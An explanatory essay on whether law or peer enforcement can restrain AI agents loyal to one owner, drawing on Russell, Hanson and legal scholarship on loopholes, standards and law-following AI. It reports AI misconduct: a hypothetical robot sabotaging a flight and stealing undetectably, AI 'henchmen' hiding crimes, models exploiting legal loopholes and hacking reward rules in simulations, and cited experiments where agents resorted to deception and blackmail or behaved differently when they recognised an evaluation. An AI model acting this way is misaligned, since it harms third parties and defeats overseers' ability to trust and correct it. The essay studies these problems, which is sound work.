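# Lawful but harmful acts by AI agents that serve one owner: what law can stop, and whether norm enforcement grows with AI

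## The argument between Stuart Russell and Robin Hanson

An AI agent is a computer system that acts for somebody, for example by booking a flight, negotiating a price or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives advice. The agent's owner is the person or organisation whose interests it serves (lawyers and economists say "principal"). A loyal agent gives weight only to its owner's preferences.

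Loyalty is roughly what a buyer would want from an AI agent and what the law already expects of people who act for others. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a human agent must put the principal's benefit first, and an AI agent should likewise learn loyalty to its principal except where an act would break the law. An agent that follows this rule could still commit lawful but harmful acts, which break no law in force but harm other people more than they benefit the owner, or breach a norm that nearly everybody holds. People already commit such acts, though not so often that life becomes unbearable. Would the same be true of millions of tireless agents, some working for owners who don't care about anyone else?

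Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that law would fail to contain AI agents that serve one owner. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that other people's agents would contain them. Russell's argument takes about two pages, and the core of Hanson's takes four sentences.

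### Russell's case against loyal AI

At this point in his book, Russell considers people other than the machine's owner, so the machine must weigh one person's wishes against another's. The simplest proposal, on page 215, is that a robot, Robbie, should ignore everyone except its owner, Harriet. Russell then shows what this would be like.

Harriet has double-booked an evening, with her twentieth anniversary dinner at seven and a meeting with the secretary-general at half past seven. Robbie had warned her, but she overrode the warning. So Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane through "some kind of computer malfunction", and the secretary-general apologizes and offers lunch the next day.

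From Harriet's point of view, nothing has gone wrong. But Robbie aims to satisfy her preferences, so how it treats other people depends on her character. If she is scrupulous, it will never consider the scheme, but if she is indifferent to strangers, it has no reason to avoid delaying them or taking money from their bank accounts.

Russell takes it as obvious that rules will have to constrain loyal machines, as laws and social norms constrain people. He examines strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. In most American states, the owner of a dog that bites a small child in a park is liable, and Harriet (or the manufacturer of her robot, Robbie) could similarly be liable for whatever Robbie does. A loyal robot would then have every reason to keep its owner out of trouble, but Harriet gets into trouble only over harm that somebody traces to her. Russell therefore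 concludes on page 216 that strict liability "simply ensures that Robbie will act undetectably".

He counts this as an instance of his loophole principle, introduced on page 203. The principle is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so or from doing something equivalent. His example is a robot ordered to fetch the coffee and not to disable its off-switch. The robot can leave the switch alone and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. Tax law is the human parallel, since people have been drafting it for thousands of years and it still has gaps.

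The moat and the undetectable theft are different kinds of failure, though. The moat is a loophole in the ordinary sense, because it satisfies the wording of the order but defeats its purpose. A robot that steals without leaving traces has simply broken the law without being caught. Better detection might help with that, but better drafting would not.

Russell thinks that even if somebody managed to prevent the outright crimes, Harriet's neighbours would still have plenty to complain about. At the supermarket, Robbie will cut in line whenever it can. If a passer-by has a heart attack on the way home, Robbie will keep walking so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. Robbie could benefit Harriet at other people's expense in innumerable ways like these, all of them "strictly legal" but intolerable on a large scale. Societies would end up passing hundreds of new laws every day to close the loopholes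 that machines kept finding.

Russell gives two reasons why legislatures don't already have to do this for people, who are selfish too. People tend to leave loopholes alone either because they broadly understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they lack the ingenuity to find the loopholes. The second reason weakens as agents become more capable, because they become more ingenious. As for the first, Robbie might understand the principles behind a rule as well as any judge does, but a loyal agent would still give them no weight unless Harriet did. On this account, people must also have some disposition to act on their understanding, and a loyal agent is designed without one.

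Russell adds that an actively sadistic Harriet would be worse than an indifferent one, because Robbie would then look for ways to hurt people. He concludes on page 217 that loyal AI will be hard to make work unless the agent also considers the preferences of people other than its owner. He does not claim that anyone knows how to build such an agent. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists open research problems, including how a machine should make decisions that affect several people. He also calls enforcing policies for beneficial AI "more problematic", given how little success anyone has had in containing malware.

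There is little evidence for any of this. "Hundreds of new laws" is a figure of speech. The only endnote to the passage on loyal AI cites a 2015 law article on liability for damage that AI causes. Russell cites nothing to support his two reasons for human restraint. They are plausible, but they are empirical claims about people, and he asserts them in a single sentence.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson spends most of his review arguing that Russell asks for a huge and expensive change in how people build AI, long before anyone knows even roughly what the systems will look like. In the past, he says, people have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent specific failures. He objects to the passage on loyal AI in one paragraph. He first remarks that any extra weight on Harriet's preferences could lead even a partly altruistic Robbie to steal or cut lines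 for her, and then turns to the setting of Russell's story.

In that story Harriet seems to be the only person with an advanced robot. Hanson replies that if nearly everyone has one, Robbie will have a hard time stealing, jumping queues or getting round the norms people live by, because "the other robots will watch for violations, and coordinate to discourage them." Smart robot servants would then be no more of a cheating problem than smart human servants are.

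Hanson has in mind a mechanism broader than law. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through their reactions to one another, or through conscience, without going to court. Queuing at a checkout is a clear example. People enforce a norm when they notice a breach and impose a sanction, meaning a response that leaves the violator worse off, such as a rebuke, damaging gossip, or exclusion from the next deal.

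Russell mentions social norms in the sentence that introduces the need for rules. In an endnote on page 319, he also grants that revenge against transgressors helps to keep members of a community in line, though he thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could work equally well. But when he asks what might restrain Robbie, he examines only liability and legislation. Hanson takes up the social norms that Russell leaves out there. He shows the same general leaning elsewhere in the review, where he doubts that laws against lies can cope with the many subtle border cases and observes that people often prefer other social mechanisms for dealing with them.

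Hanson's reply applies only to a world in which most people have agents about as good as Harriet's. He does not discuss the years before that, or a world in which a few owners can always afford much better agents than everyone else.

Hanson's argument also relies heavily on comparing robots with human servants, who have interests and scruples. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described the employee of economic theory as someone who would rather be at home drinking beer and watching football, and whom the employer has to motivate with pay, status and sanctions. A robot, he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, "has no interests of its own". That sounds better for the employer, but it may remove a safeguard for everyone else, because a human servant ordered to push to the front of a queue has to face the disapproval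 of the people in it and might refuse to go. Hanson's comparison holds if human servants behave tolerably only because other people would otherwise punish them. If embarrassment or decency also restrains them, the other robots would have to supply the missing restraint.

Glaring at Robbie achieves nothing unless it leaves Harriet worse off. A reader who commented on Hanson's review asked a related question about ems, the hypothetical software copies of human minds that Hanson has written a book about. If one copy commits an offence, should people punish that copy or all the copies? The same question arises for an AI agent that runs in a thousand instances at once. The natural answer is to sanction the owner, which requires knowing who the owner is.

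### Crimes and lawful harms

Russell and Hanson both mix crimes with lawful but harmful acts, though the two need different remedies. Sabotaging an aircraft's schedule and draining a bank account are already crimes, while pushing in at the checkout and walking past someone having a heart attack are lawful in Russell's account. Hanson lists stealing, line-cutting and loophole-hunting in one sentence, as though the same watchfulness would deal with all of them.

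Police and courts can deal with a theft once somebody identifies the thief, so nearly all the difficulty lies in detection. In the queue case, everyone present can see what Robbie did, but no court will hear the complaint, and the open question is whether anybody will bother to respond. An undetected crime is therefore weak evidence about whether legislators can write rules fast enough. Russell's claim about the limits of legislation rests on the lawful cases, where norms have to work without help from the law.

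The lawful cases also differ from one another. If Robbie jumps ahead of five shoppers who all take equally long to pay, Harriet gains five turns at the till, each shopper loses one, and the total waiting time is unchanged. The act is objectionable because it breaks a norm. In the heart attack case, the objection is that a life matters far more than a tub of ice cream. Hanson's mechanism looks much better suited to the queue, where five people each have a small grievance and can see who caused it, than to the heart attack, where the man on the pavement has a very large grievance but is in no position to pursue it.

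### Four claims to test

Without Harriet and Robbie, the dispute comes down to four claims about the world:

- Law cannot close the gaps. Legislators and courts will not keep pace with agents that search for harmful acts which no law forbids.
- People hold back from such acts for reasons that an AI agent may lack.
- Where most people have capable agents, those agents will detect violations of norms.
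- Having detected a violation, they will punish it.

Russell's argument depends on both his claim about law and his claim about human restraint. If law could close the gaps, agents' lack of scruples would matter much less, and if agents shared human scruples, the gaps would matter no more than they do today. Hanson's argument depends on both detection and punishment. He can accept the rest of what Russell says, since he doesn't defend legislation. Their positions are therefore less opposed than they sound. Law could fail as Russell expects while agents police one another as Hanson expects. Law could also cope better than Russell thinks, and the mutual policing might never develop.

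Detection and punishment are usually treated as a pair. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), for example, describes enforcement as detecting and penalising violations, and in its simulations badly behaved agents abused the system by filing false reports against rivals. The two steps should be tested separately because greater capability affects them differently. More capable agents would presumably notice more violations, since they could watch without tiring and compare records with one another. But Robbie would also get better at hiding what it did, and the delayed plane passed for a malfunction, so even for detection the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

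Even if a loyal agent notices Robbie pushing in front of a stranger, it will respond only if its own owner stands to gain. That owner may gain most by leaving the trouble and expense to somebody else, a problem economists call second-order free riding. Hanson says the other robots will "coordinate", but he does not explain how agents that care only about their owners would come to do so.

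## Legal theory: how far law reaches acts that no rule forbids

Russell expects loyal agents to find gaps in the law faster than legislators can close them. Companies and rich taxpayers have long paid lawyers to find such gaps, and that history offers plenty of evidence about how gaps arise and which repairs last. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia to describe "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it.

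In one of her examples, the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, and some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement, but the company now bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business, and sold hot water to the institutions. Water carried no VAT, so the arrangement avoided the tax.

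### Why written law has gaps

Laws have gaps because legislators cannot foresee every situation and because they make drafting mistakes. Some gaps are presumably deliberate, since bills go through lobbying and compromise. Even carefully chosen words allow more than one reading, and software can already exploit this. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models with competing goals in settings that included tax law, and found that they selectively misread ambiguous requests.

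McBarnet stresses that creative compliance takes more than a gap in the law. It also takes an attitude that treats law as raw material to work on, and enough money or know-how to do the work. A loyal agent with an indifferent owner would treat law this way by design, and it would make the work much cheaper. A university can save enough on fuel to pay for the lawyers, but no household would bother unless an agent could set up the company and file the paperwork for a few pounds.

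It is often unclear whether such a scheme is lawful. According to McBarnet, nobody can know until a court has ruled, and many schemes succeed only because nobody contests them. For American tax, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes "viable" strategies, which have enough legal basis to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses them, from "correct" ones, which would also survive in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope that no auditor will examine them.

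### Amending the rule

When legislators rewrite a rule to close a gap, people may find another. British employers once avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying large bonuses in shares. Legislators extended the contribution to any payment in a commodity traded on a recognised exchange, so employers switched to fine wine, which is easy to sell but does not trade on one. McBarnet thinks precise wording makes rules easier to get around, because people know exactly what to avoid.

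In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations with known loopholes, leaving out the amendments that had later closed them. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding plans that scored well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the system added a patch to the rules and the search continued.

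The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the simulations, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Its later plans often reused the old trick, changing it only to fit the wording of the patch.

This supports Russell, though less than it might seem to. Scores usually peaked early, so the later loopholes were worth less to their users. The untrained model also recovered 54% when Liu and colleagues sampled it many times, presumably in part because its pretraining data already included text about these well-known cases. And the simulation left out human review of new rules and monitoring after they take effect. The experiment shows that patching doesn't exhaust the supply of loopholes, but it doesn't measure how much damage the remaining ones would do.

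Amendment therefore works against a loophole that somebody has already found. An agent would lose that one and look for the next.

### Replacing rules with standards

A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 90 km/h. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court to judge afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. Someone who drives at 89 km/h in thick fog obeys the speed limit but breaches the duty of care. Standards are harder to get round by clever wording, because they state their purpose fairly directly.

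McBarnet's best example is how companies avoided a British rule that required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. So A would split B's shares and board seats equally with its bank, but give its own directors two votes each. A then controlled B without meeting either test, and could keep B's debts out of its own accounts. The Companies Act 1989 added a broader definition, based on whether A actually dominated B. An AI agent that invented a new share structure would gain little under that definition, because any structure that gave A real control would count.

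Other standards apply to much more of life. Nuisance, in English law, covers unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner had guns fired on his own land to disturb the breeding of his neighbour's foxes. He was otherwise free to shoot there, but the court granted an injunction against him. Nuisance could also cover a loyal agent that ran noisy machinery all night because electricity was cheaper then, even if no regulation mentioned such machines.

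The US Congress was responding to the problem that Russell describes when it created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and forbade "unfair methods of competition" without listing them. A congressional committee explained that if Congress banned every known unfair practice, it would immediately have to start again. The Commission can now act against a business practice that causes consumers substantial injury if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. This test comes close to banning lawful but harmful acts, though it applies only in commerce and private persons cannot sue under it.

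Good faith is the standard most relevant to agents that search contracts for traps. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), a tenant asked its landlord for financing. A clause in the lease let the tenant buy the property cheaply if the negotiations failed, and the landlord seemed to have forgotten this. An American appeals court held that deliberately exploiting the other side's oversight would be bad faith, and sent the case back for a trial on the tenant's intent. Such a trial would be awkward if Robbie had made the request for Harriet, because she may never have heard of the clause and it isn't clear what it would mean for Robbie to intend a trick. A court could instead ask what a reasonable owner would have allowed, but that would change the test.

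None of this helps the shoppers in Russell's queue. They have no contract with Harriet, she isn't selling them anything, and nobody's land is involved. But in Germany and France it is a crime not to help someone in grave danger when one could do so safely, so a human passer-by could not lawfully ignore the heart attack. Those statutes were written for people, though, and it is uncertain whether they would apply to an owner whose robot walked past.

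### Overriding the wording: anti-avoidance rules and abuse of right

Tax law goes further, because a general anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that satisfies all the specific provisions but defeats their purpose. McBarnet counts Australia's rule among her "super-principles", which override literal compliance.

Canada's Supreme Court applied such a rule in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Canadian law generally stops a company from using its old business losses to reduce tax after someone else acquires control of it and changes the business. An investor used a contract to get most of the practical benefits of controlling a company with large unused losses, without acquiring legal control. The court found that the arrangement defeated the purpose of the restriction, so it denied the deductions.

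The rule would work the same way if software had designed the arrangement, since the court compares the result with the purpose of the law. But someone still has to notice the arrangement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI that has all the world's laws and financial information and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Some of its schemes might be too complicated for people ever to notice, and the article concludes that sanctions "will surely fail" in such cases. "Surely" seems too strong, because a tax inspector can see that a profitable company pays no tax before understanding how. The article's conclusion is more convincing where the losses fall on many people who each lose a little.

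Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, have a similar doctrine outside tax called abuse of right, which applies when someone uses a legal right in a way that the law will not protect. In the *Clément-Bayard* case (1915), a French landowner put up tall wooden frames topped with iron spikes on his own land, beside a neighbour's airship hangar. The frames had no use except to cause trouble, and the spikes damaged an airship. France's highest court upheld an award of damages and an order to remove the spikes.

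English law took the opposite view in *Bradford Corporation v Pickles* (1895). Pickles interfered with water under his land that would otherwise have reached the city's supply, allegedly to make the city buy him out. The House of Lords held that his motive did not matter, because he was entitled to do it.

Whether abuse of right would cover Robbie's acts depends on the version of the doctrine. A version that requires an intention to harm would cover only an agent with a sadistic owner, because an agent with an indifferent owner harms people as a side effect of getting her something she wants. Dutch law is more promising because the Dutch Civil Code also treats exercising a right as abuse when the harm to others is out of all reasonable proportion to the benefit. That covers many lawful but harmful acts, provided that someone is willing to sue.

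### The price of standards

Standards catch much more than rules do, but using them everywhere would leave people unsure what the law allows. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, whereas people who want to obey a duty of "reasonable" conduct have to guess what a judge will think, and some will give up harmless or useful activities to be safe. Standards also give judges a great deal of discretion. Two judges may disagree about the same act, and both decide after the event what the defendant should have done.

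Standards also take a lot of work to apply. Legislators do most of the work on a rule once, when they draft it, while a standard needs a fresh argument in every disputed case. *Deans Knight* concerned deductions for the tax years 2009 to 2012, and the final ruling came in 2023. This is tolerable as long as strange schemes are rare. If ten thousand agents each devised a slightly different scheme with a plausible legal argument, the courts would face ten thousand disputes. Standards probably resolve Russell's worry about drafting, but they move much of the work from parliaments to courts.

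### Who answers for an agent's acts

In American law, an agency relationship arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control (Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). What the agent does within its authority generally binds the principal. A human agent who exceeds that authority can become personally liable. Software cannot pay damages or go to prison, as *AI Agents and the Law* points out, so liability has to fall on the owner, the company that deployed the agent, or its maker.

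Courts have not found this especially hard so far. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a cheaper fare, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention the case but advise against treating software as a human agent. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against. They also note that AI agents usually reach shops through programming interfaces, which limit what the agents can do. Kolt is less confident, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

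Agency law can settle who pays for a wrongful act. It cannot make a lawful act wrongful.

### Strict liability in numbers

A little arithmetic shows when Russell is right that strict liability would only teach Robbie to hide.

Suppose an act does harm of 100 and people trace it to Harriet one time in ten. If she pays compensation of 100 only when they do, the act costs her 10 on average. To make her bear the whole harm on average, damages must equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, or 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000. If Robbie cuts that chance to one in a hundred, damages must be 10,000.

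| Damages when caught | Average cost if caught 1 time in 10 | Average cost if caught 1 time in 100 | Saved by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The last column shows that damages large enough to make up for poor detection also encourage concealment. If covering its tracks costs Robbie 20, hiding isn't worthwhile when damages are 100, but it is when they are 1,000. Russell's claim therefore holds only where hiding is cheap compared with the damages. A law requiring agents to keep records they cannot alter might do more good than raising the damages.

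Harriet may also be unable to pay. If everything she owns is worth 2,000 and the chance of detection is one in a hundred, she can lose only 20 on average, whatever the court orders. She then profits on average from any act that gains her more than 20, even if it costs somebody else 100. Compulsory insurance or liability for the manufacturer would help with this, but neither would make detection more likely.

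Another difficulty is that robots respond to sanctions only as far as their algorithms account for them, while the law often relies on human traits such as fear of prison (Lemley and Casey 2019, *Remedies for Robots*). A loyal agent does account for its owner's losses, so damages should influence it. But it would weigh only their expected cost and any fear its owner has of being caught.

Morality gives people a further reason to behave. *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell, 2001) compares law and morality as systems of incentives. Law mainly threatens sanctions, while morality works through guilt and disapproval, and through the good feelings and praise that follow good acts. Shavell judges their effectiveness partly by how large and how likely the sanctions are. Guilt has a clear advantage in likelihood, because wrongdoers always know what they did. Suppose guilt over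 the act in the example would be as unpleasant for Harriet as losing 15. That is more than the average cost of 10 under ordinary compensation, and it stays at 15 however well she hides the act. But if Robbie acts for her and she never finds out, she feels no guilt, and a loyal agent has none of its own.

These calculations all assume that Harriet owes damages once she is caught. But even under strict liability, the victim must have suffered a harm that the law recognises, such as a dog bite. Losing a place in a queue is not such a harm, so the damages are zero and better detection changes nothing. A penalty also does little to deter a plan that stays within the rules. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, multiplying the penalties in the rules by up to 20 delayed the model's first success, but it still found most of the historical loopholes. A law-following AI, designed to refuse unlawful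 acts even when its owner wants them, would not refuse to push into a queue, because doing so is lawful.

### When everyone uses the same loophole

Many loopholes survive because few people use them. For example, a restaurant might have 100 tables, each booked once an evening, and allow free cancellation. A diner who can't decide when to eat could reserve five tables at different times and cancel four at the last minute. If two diners do this, they leave eight tables empty, which the restaurant can tolerate. If every diner's agent does it, 20 diners book all 100 tables, and 80 stand empty while the restaurant turns people away.

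Each diner's conduct and the law are the same in both cases. Standards work badly here because a court would look at one diner, who held four tables and cancelled as the terms allowed, while the harm comes from the combined effect of many diners' bookings. Capable agents could produce many cases like this by doing for everyone what only a few pushy people now bother to do.

The restaurant can respond without Parliament, by taking a deposit or programming its booking system to refuse a second reservation under the same name. Russell imagines hundreds of new laws a day but leaves out that businesses can change their own terms in an afternoon. However, everyone then has to pay a deposit because some people abused free cancellation, and agents may start booking under other names. Legislatures have sometimes stepped in where private terms failed, for example with statutes against ticket-buying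 bots. Private terms also don't cover the pavement where the man has his heart attack, because no business controls it.

### Using AI to find loopholes first

Lawmakers could use the same tools as people trying to get round the law. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme said their goal was Shelter Check, a system that would let the US Congress, the courts and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do.

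Their 2025 study tested how close language models were to this. They collected 36 known tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, they gave a model the background facts, the goals and the relevant legal texts, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 of the 36 attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In it, an investment fund makes two opposite bets and sells the losing one while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The other investors then put in more money, so that most of the taxable gain on the winning bet goes to them.

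Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so these numbers are probably low. But the researchers had made the task easier by picking out the relevant passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law. Claude 4 also called 20 of the 36 known strategies viable after the researchers had altered them so that they could not work. A tax authority that used such a model would have to pay experts to sort through many false alarms.

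In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translated tax rules into code and let simulated agents explore what the rules allowed. *LegalSim* (2025) applies a similar idea to court procedure, where a party can use legal steps to impose cost and delay on its opponent. It recommends testing procedures in a simulation before anyone adopts them, and automatically flagging long chains of steps that mainly burden the other side. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation to test whether models could find them.

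Lawmakers' one real advantage over evaders is that they can test a draft law before anyone else sees it. If both sides use similar AI models, lawmakers should find many of the loopholes that an evader would. But an evader needs only one serious gap, while lawmakers have to close them all, including those in laws already in force.

But a gap in the law can stay open after it is found, as one of the regulations in the simulations by Liu and colleagues shows. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 governs how cheap generic drugs reach the American market. Brand-name companies learned to stack several automatic 30-month delays on a rival's approval, and Congress limited them to one in 2003. The companies also paid rivals to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court opened such deals to challenge under competition law. The trained model's patches followed the same order. The model then proposed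 limits on "product hopping", which means moving patients to a slightly changed drug before the generic version arrives. Congress had found that gap without the model's help. A bill to close it was introduced in 2025 but had still not passed by 2026.

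## Designing agents that hold back by themselves

Courts and legislatures restrain an agent from outside, usually only after it has harmed somebody. Developers could instead build restraint into the agent, so that it refuses certain acts even when they would benefit its owner. The narrowest proposal is an agent that obeys the law. Broader proposals would have it respect the purposes behind the law, or give some weight to the interests of everyone its acts affect.

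### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should serve their owners but refuse to break the law for them, even when nobody would find out. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its owner too much, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Russell's Robbie, which steals undetectably so that Harriet never has to pay, is a henchman.

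AI henchmen might be better at crime than the people they replace. A human accomplice may betray the boss in return for a lighter sentence, but an AI agent has no sentence to bargain over. Its owner may be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. A henchman also lacks the respect for the law that is part of why many people obey it.

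O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents in government. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, because the agent is not a person in law, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass a test of law-following before taking government jobs. They are much less sure what to require of private owners.

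They are also unsure which laws should count. The core of criminal and constitutional law comes first, along with basic tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs. Obeying every law may be too burdensome. They also leave open how much legal risk an agent may run, which matters for schemes like the sale of the university boilers, whose legality is often unclear until a court rules. An agent that had to be 99% sure a scheme was legal would turn most of them down, while one that needed only a plausible argument would go ahead. One option they discuss is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

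It isn't clear what it would mean for software to break the law. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so at present AI systems have no legal duties to follow. One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. A law-following Robbie would then have to help the man with the heart attack in Germany or France, because a human passer-by would. O'Keefe prefers to impose duties on agents directly, since they can do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once. Courts may also need new doctrines for deciding when several copies of a model count as one actor.

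Under either approach, a law-following Robbie delays no planes and empties no bank accounts. But it still pushes into the queue and, where there is no duty to rescue, walks past the heart attack victim. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, noting that many immoral acts are legal, "often rightfully so". They stop at the law because an agent that refuses lawful requests on moral grounds usually applies the morality of the company that built it. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 refused to draw white couples although it drew couples of other races. In a democracy, laws have a better claim to represent the public, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

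This is a good argument against letting a company decide contested political questions, but a much weaker one against teaching an agent to queue, because nearly everyone already agrees about queuing.

### Agents that follow the purpose of a law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways to use law in designing agents. Developers could make agents comply with legal rules, teach them the methods judges use to interpret rules, and borrow legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation.

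What an agent does with a loophole depends largely on how it interprets rules. A textualist agent keeps closely to a rule's words, while a purposive agent also considers what the rule is for. A textualist agent could have suggested the fine-wine bonuses that British employers used to avoid national insurance. A purposive agent would have seen that the rule was meant to cover pay disguised as goods, and declined to suggest them. It would have applied something like a general anti-avoidance rule to itself, years before any court could.

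Kolt and colleagues list both methods as options without choosing between them. They doubt that current AI systems can do the moral reasoning that some purposive theories require. They also describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", to be combined with other ways of making AI safe and ethical.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, wants developers to use law as a "coach" as well as an umpire, so that agents learn from how law has handled similar problems among people. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. ChatGPT would learn from agency law to choose the room that suits the user, even if another would earn its developer a higher commission, and from criminal law not to blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind.

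Blackmail is already a crime, so this example doesn't show that legal alignment would prevent lawful harm. But an agent could apply a legal principle more widely than a court does. Good faith binds the parties to a contract, and a developer could train an agent to show similar consideration to strangers, for instance by not holding five restaurant tables when its owner needs one. Boeglin also draws on the law's treatment of risks that people impose on society at large, which would be a natural starting point. Somebody then has to decide how far to extend the principle, and once an agent goes beyond what any court would order, its developer can no longer claim that the public chose the rule.

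### Doubts about whether training would work

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of law-following AI is feasible but doubts the technical side. An agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to work out what the law is meant to achieve. Hernandez Delgado writes that the second approach "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of giving AI systems good values, which law-following was supposed to avoid.

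That objection seems too pessimistic for many loopholes. A reader can understand why Parliament taxed bonuses paid in commodities without judging whether the tax was fair, and a statute's history often helps explain its purpose. The objection is stronger for open standards such as "unreasonable" interference with a neighbour, because applying them means deciding how much people should put up with.

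Hernandez Delgado also fears "performative compliance", where an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once oversight weakens. Some experiments support this concern. In work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, capable agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Other experiments found that models could recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends testing whether agents behave differently in different contexts, and monitoring them after release.

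The same doubt applies to any restraint that developers try to train into an agent, including concern for other people. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that existing methods offer no strong guarantee. How much this matters depends on the act. Shoppers could tolerate agents that jump one supermarket queue in twenty, but nobody should accept that failure rate from an agent that controls weapons.

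### Rules that developers have published

According to Kolt and colleagues, the leading developers mainly train models to follow users' instructions, advance the developer's interests, and avoid taking part in some kinds of harmful behaviour. The developers therefore don't aim to build purely loyal agents. They mostly write the specifications for how their models should behave themselves.

O'Keefe and colleagues quote two rules that AI companies have set for their models. In its 2023 "constitution" for Claude, Anthropic told the model to prefer responses least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI required them to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions directly. Anthropic's rule covers slightly more lawful conduct, because plenty of manipulation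 is legal. A model could follow either rule and still push into a queue. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, so the 2023 wording is evidence only of how such rules started.

An older formula, which a group of Anthropic researchers suggested in 2021, goes further by asking that AI be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A harmless agent would presumably avoid harming strangers even where the law did not protect them. But the formula doesn't settle how to weigh harm to a stranger against help to the user, and Boeglin calls it hardly a comprehensive guide. A published rule may also poorly predict what a model does once its owner tells it to maximise profit, which simulations can test directly.

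### Giving weight to other people

Russell's remedy, an agent that also considers other people's preferences, does not depend on the law. Hanson argues that such an agent could still steal or cut in line if it gave its owner's preferences any extra weight, and a little algebra shows how far he is right.

Suppose an act benefits Harriet by *b* and harms other people by *h* in total. Robbie multiplies the harm to others by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, so it acts when *b* is greater than *w* × *h*, which means when *h* is less than *b* ÷ *w*. Robbie will still do acts that do more harm than good when *h* is between *b* and *b* ÷ *w*.

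If Harriet gains 10, that range runs from 10 to 20 when *w* is 0.5, and from 10 to about 11 when *w* is 0.9. It disappears when *w* is 1 and has no upper limit when *w* is 0, as it is for a loyal agent.

Suppose Harriet has 100 opportunities and would gain 10 from each. Other people would lose 1 from the first, 2 from the second, and so on up to 100 from the last.

| Weight on others (*w*) | Acts Robbie does | Harriet's gain | Harm to others | Net effect |
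|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 45 | +45 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 110 | 66 | +44 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 190 | 190 | 0 |
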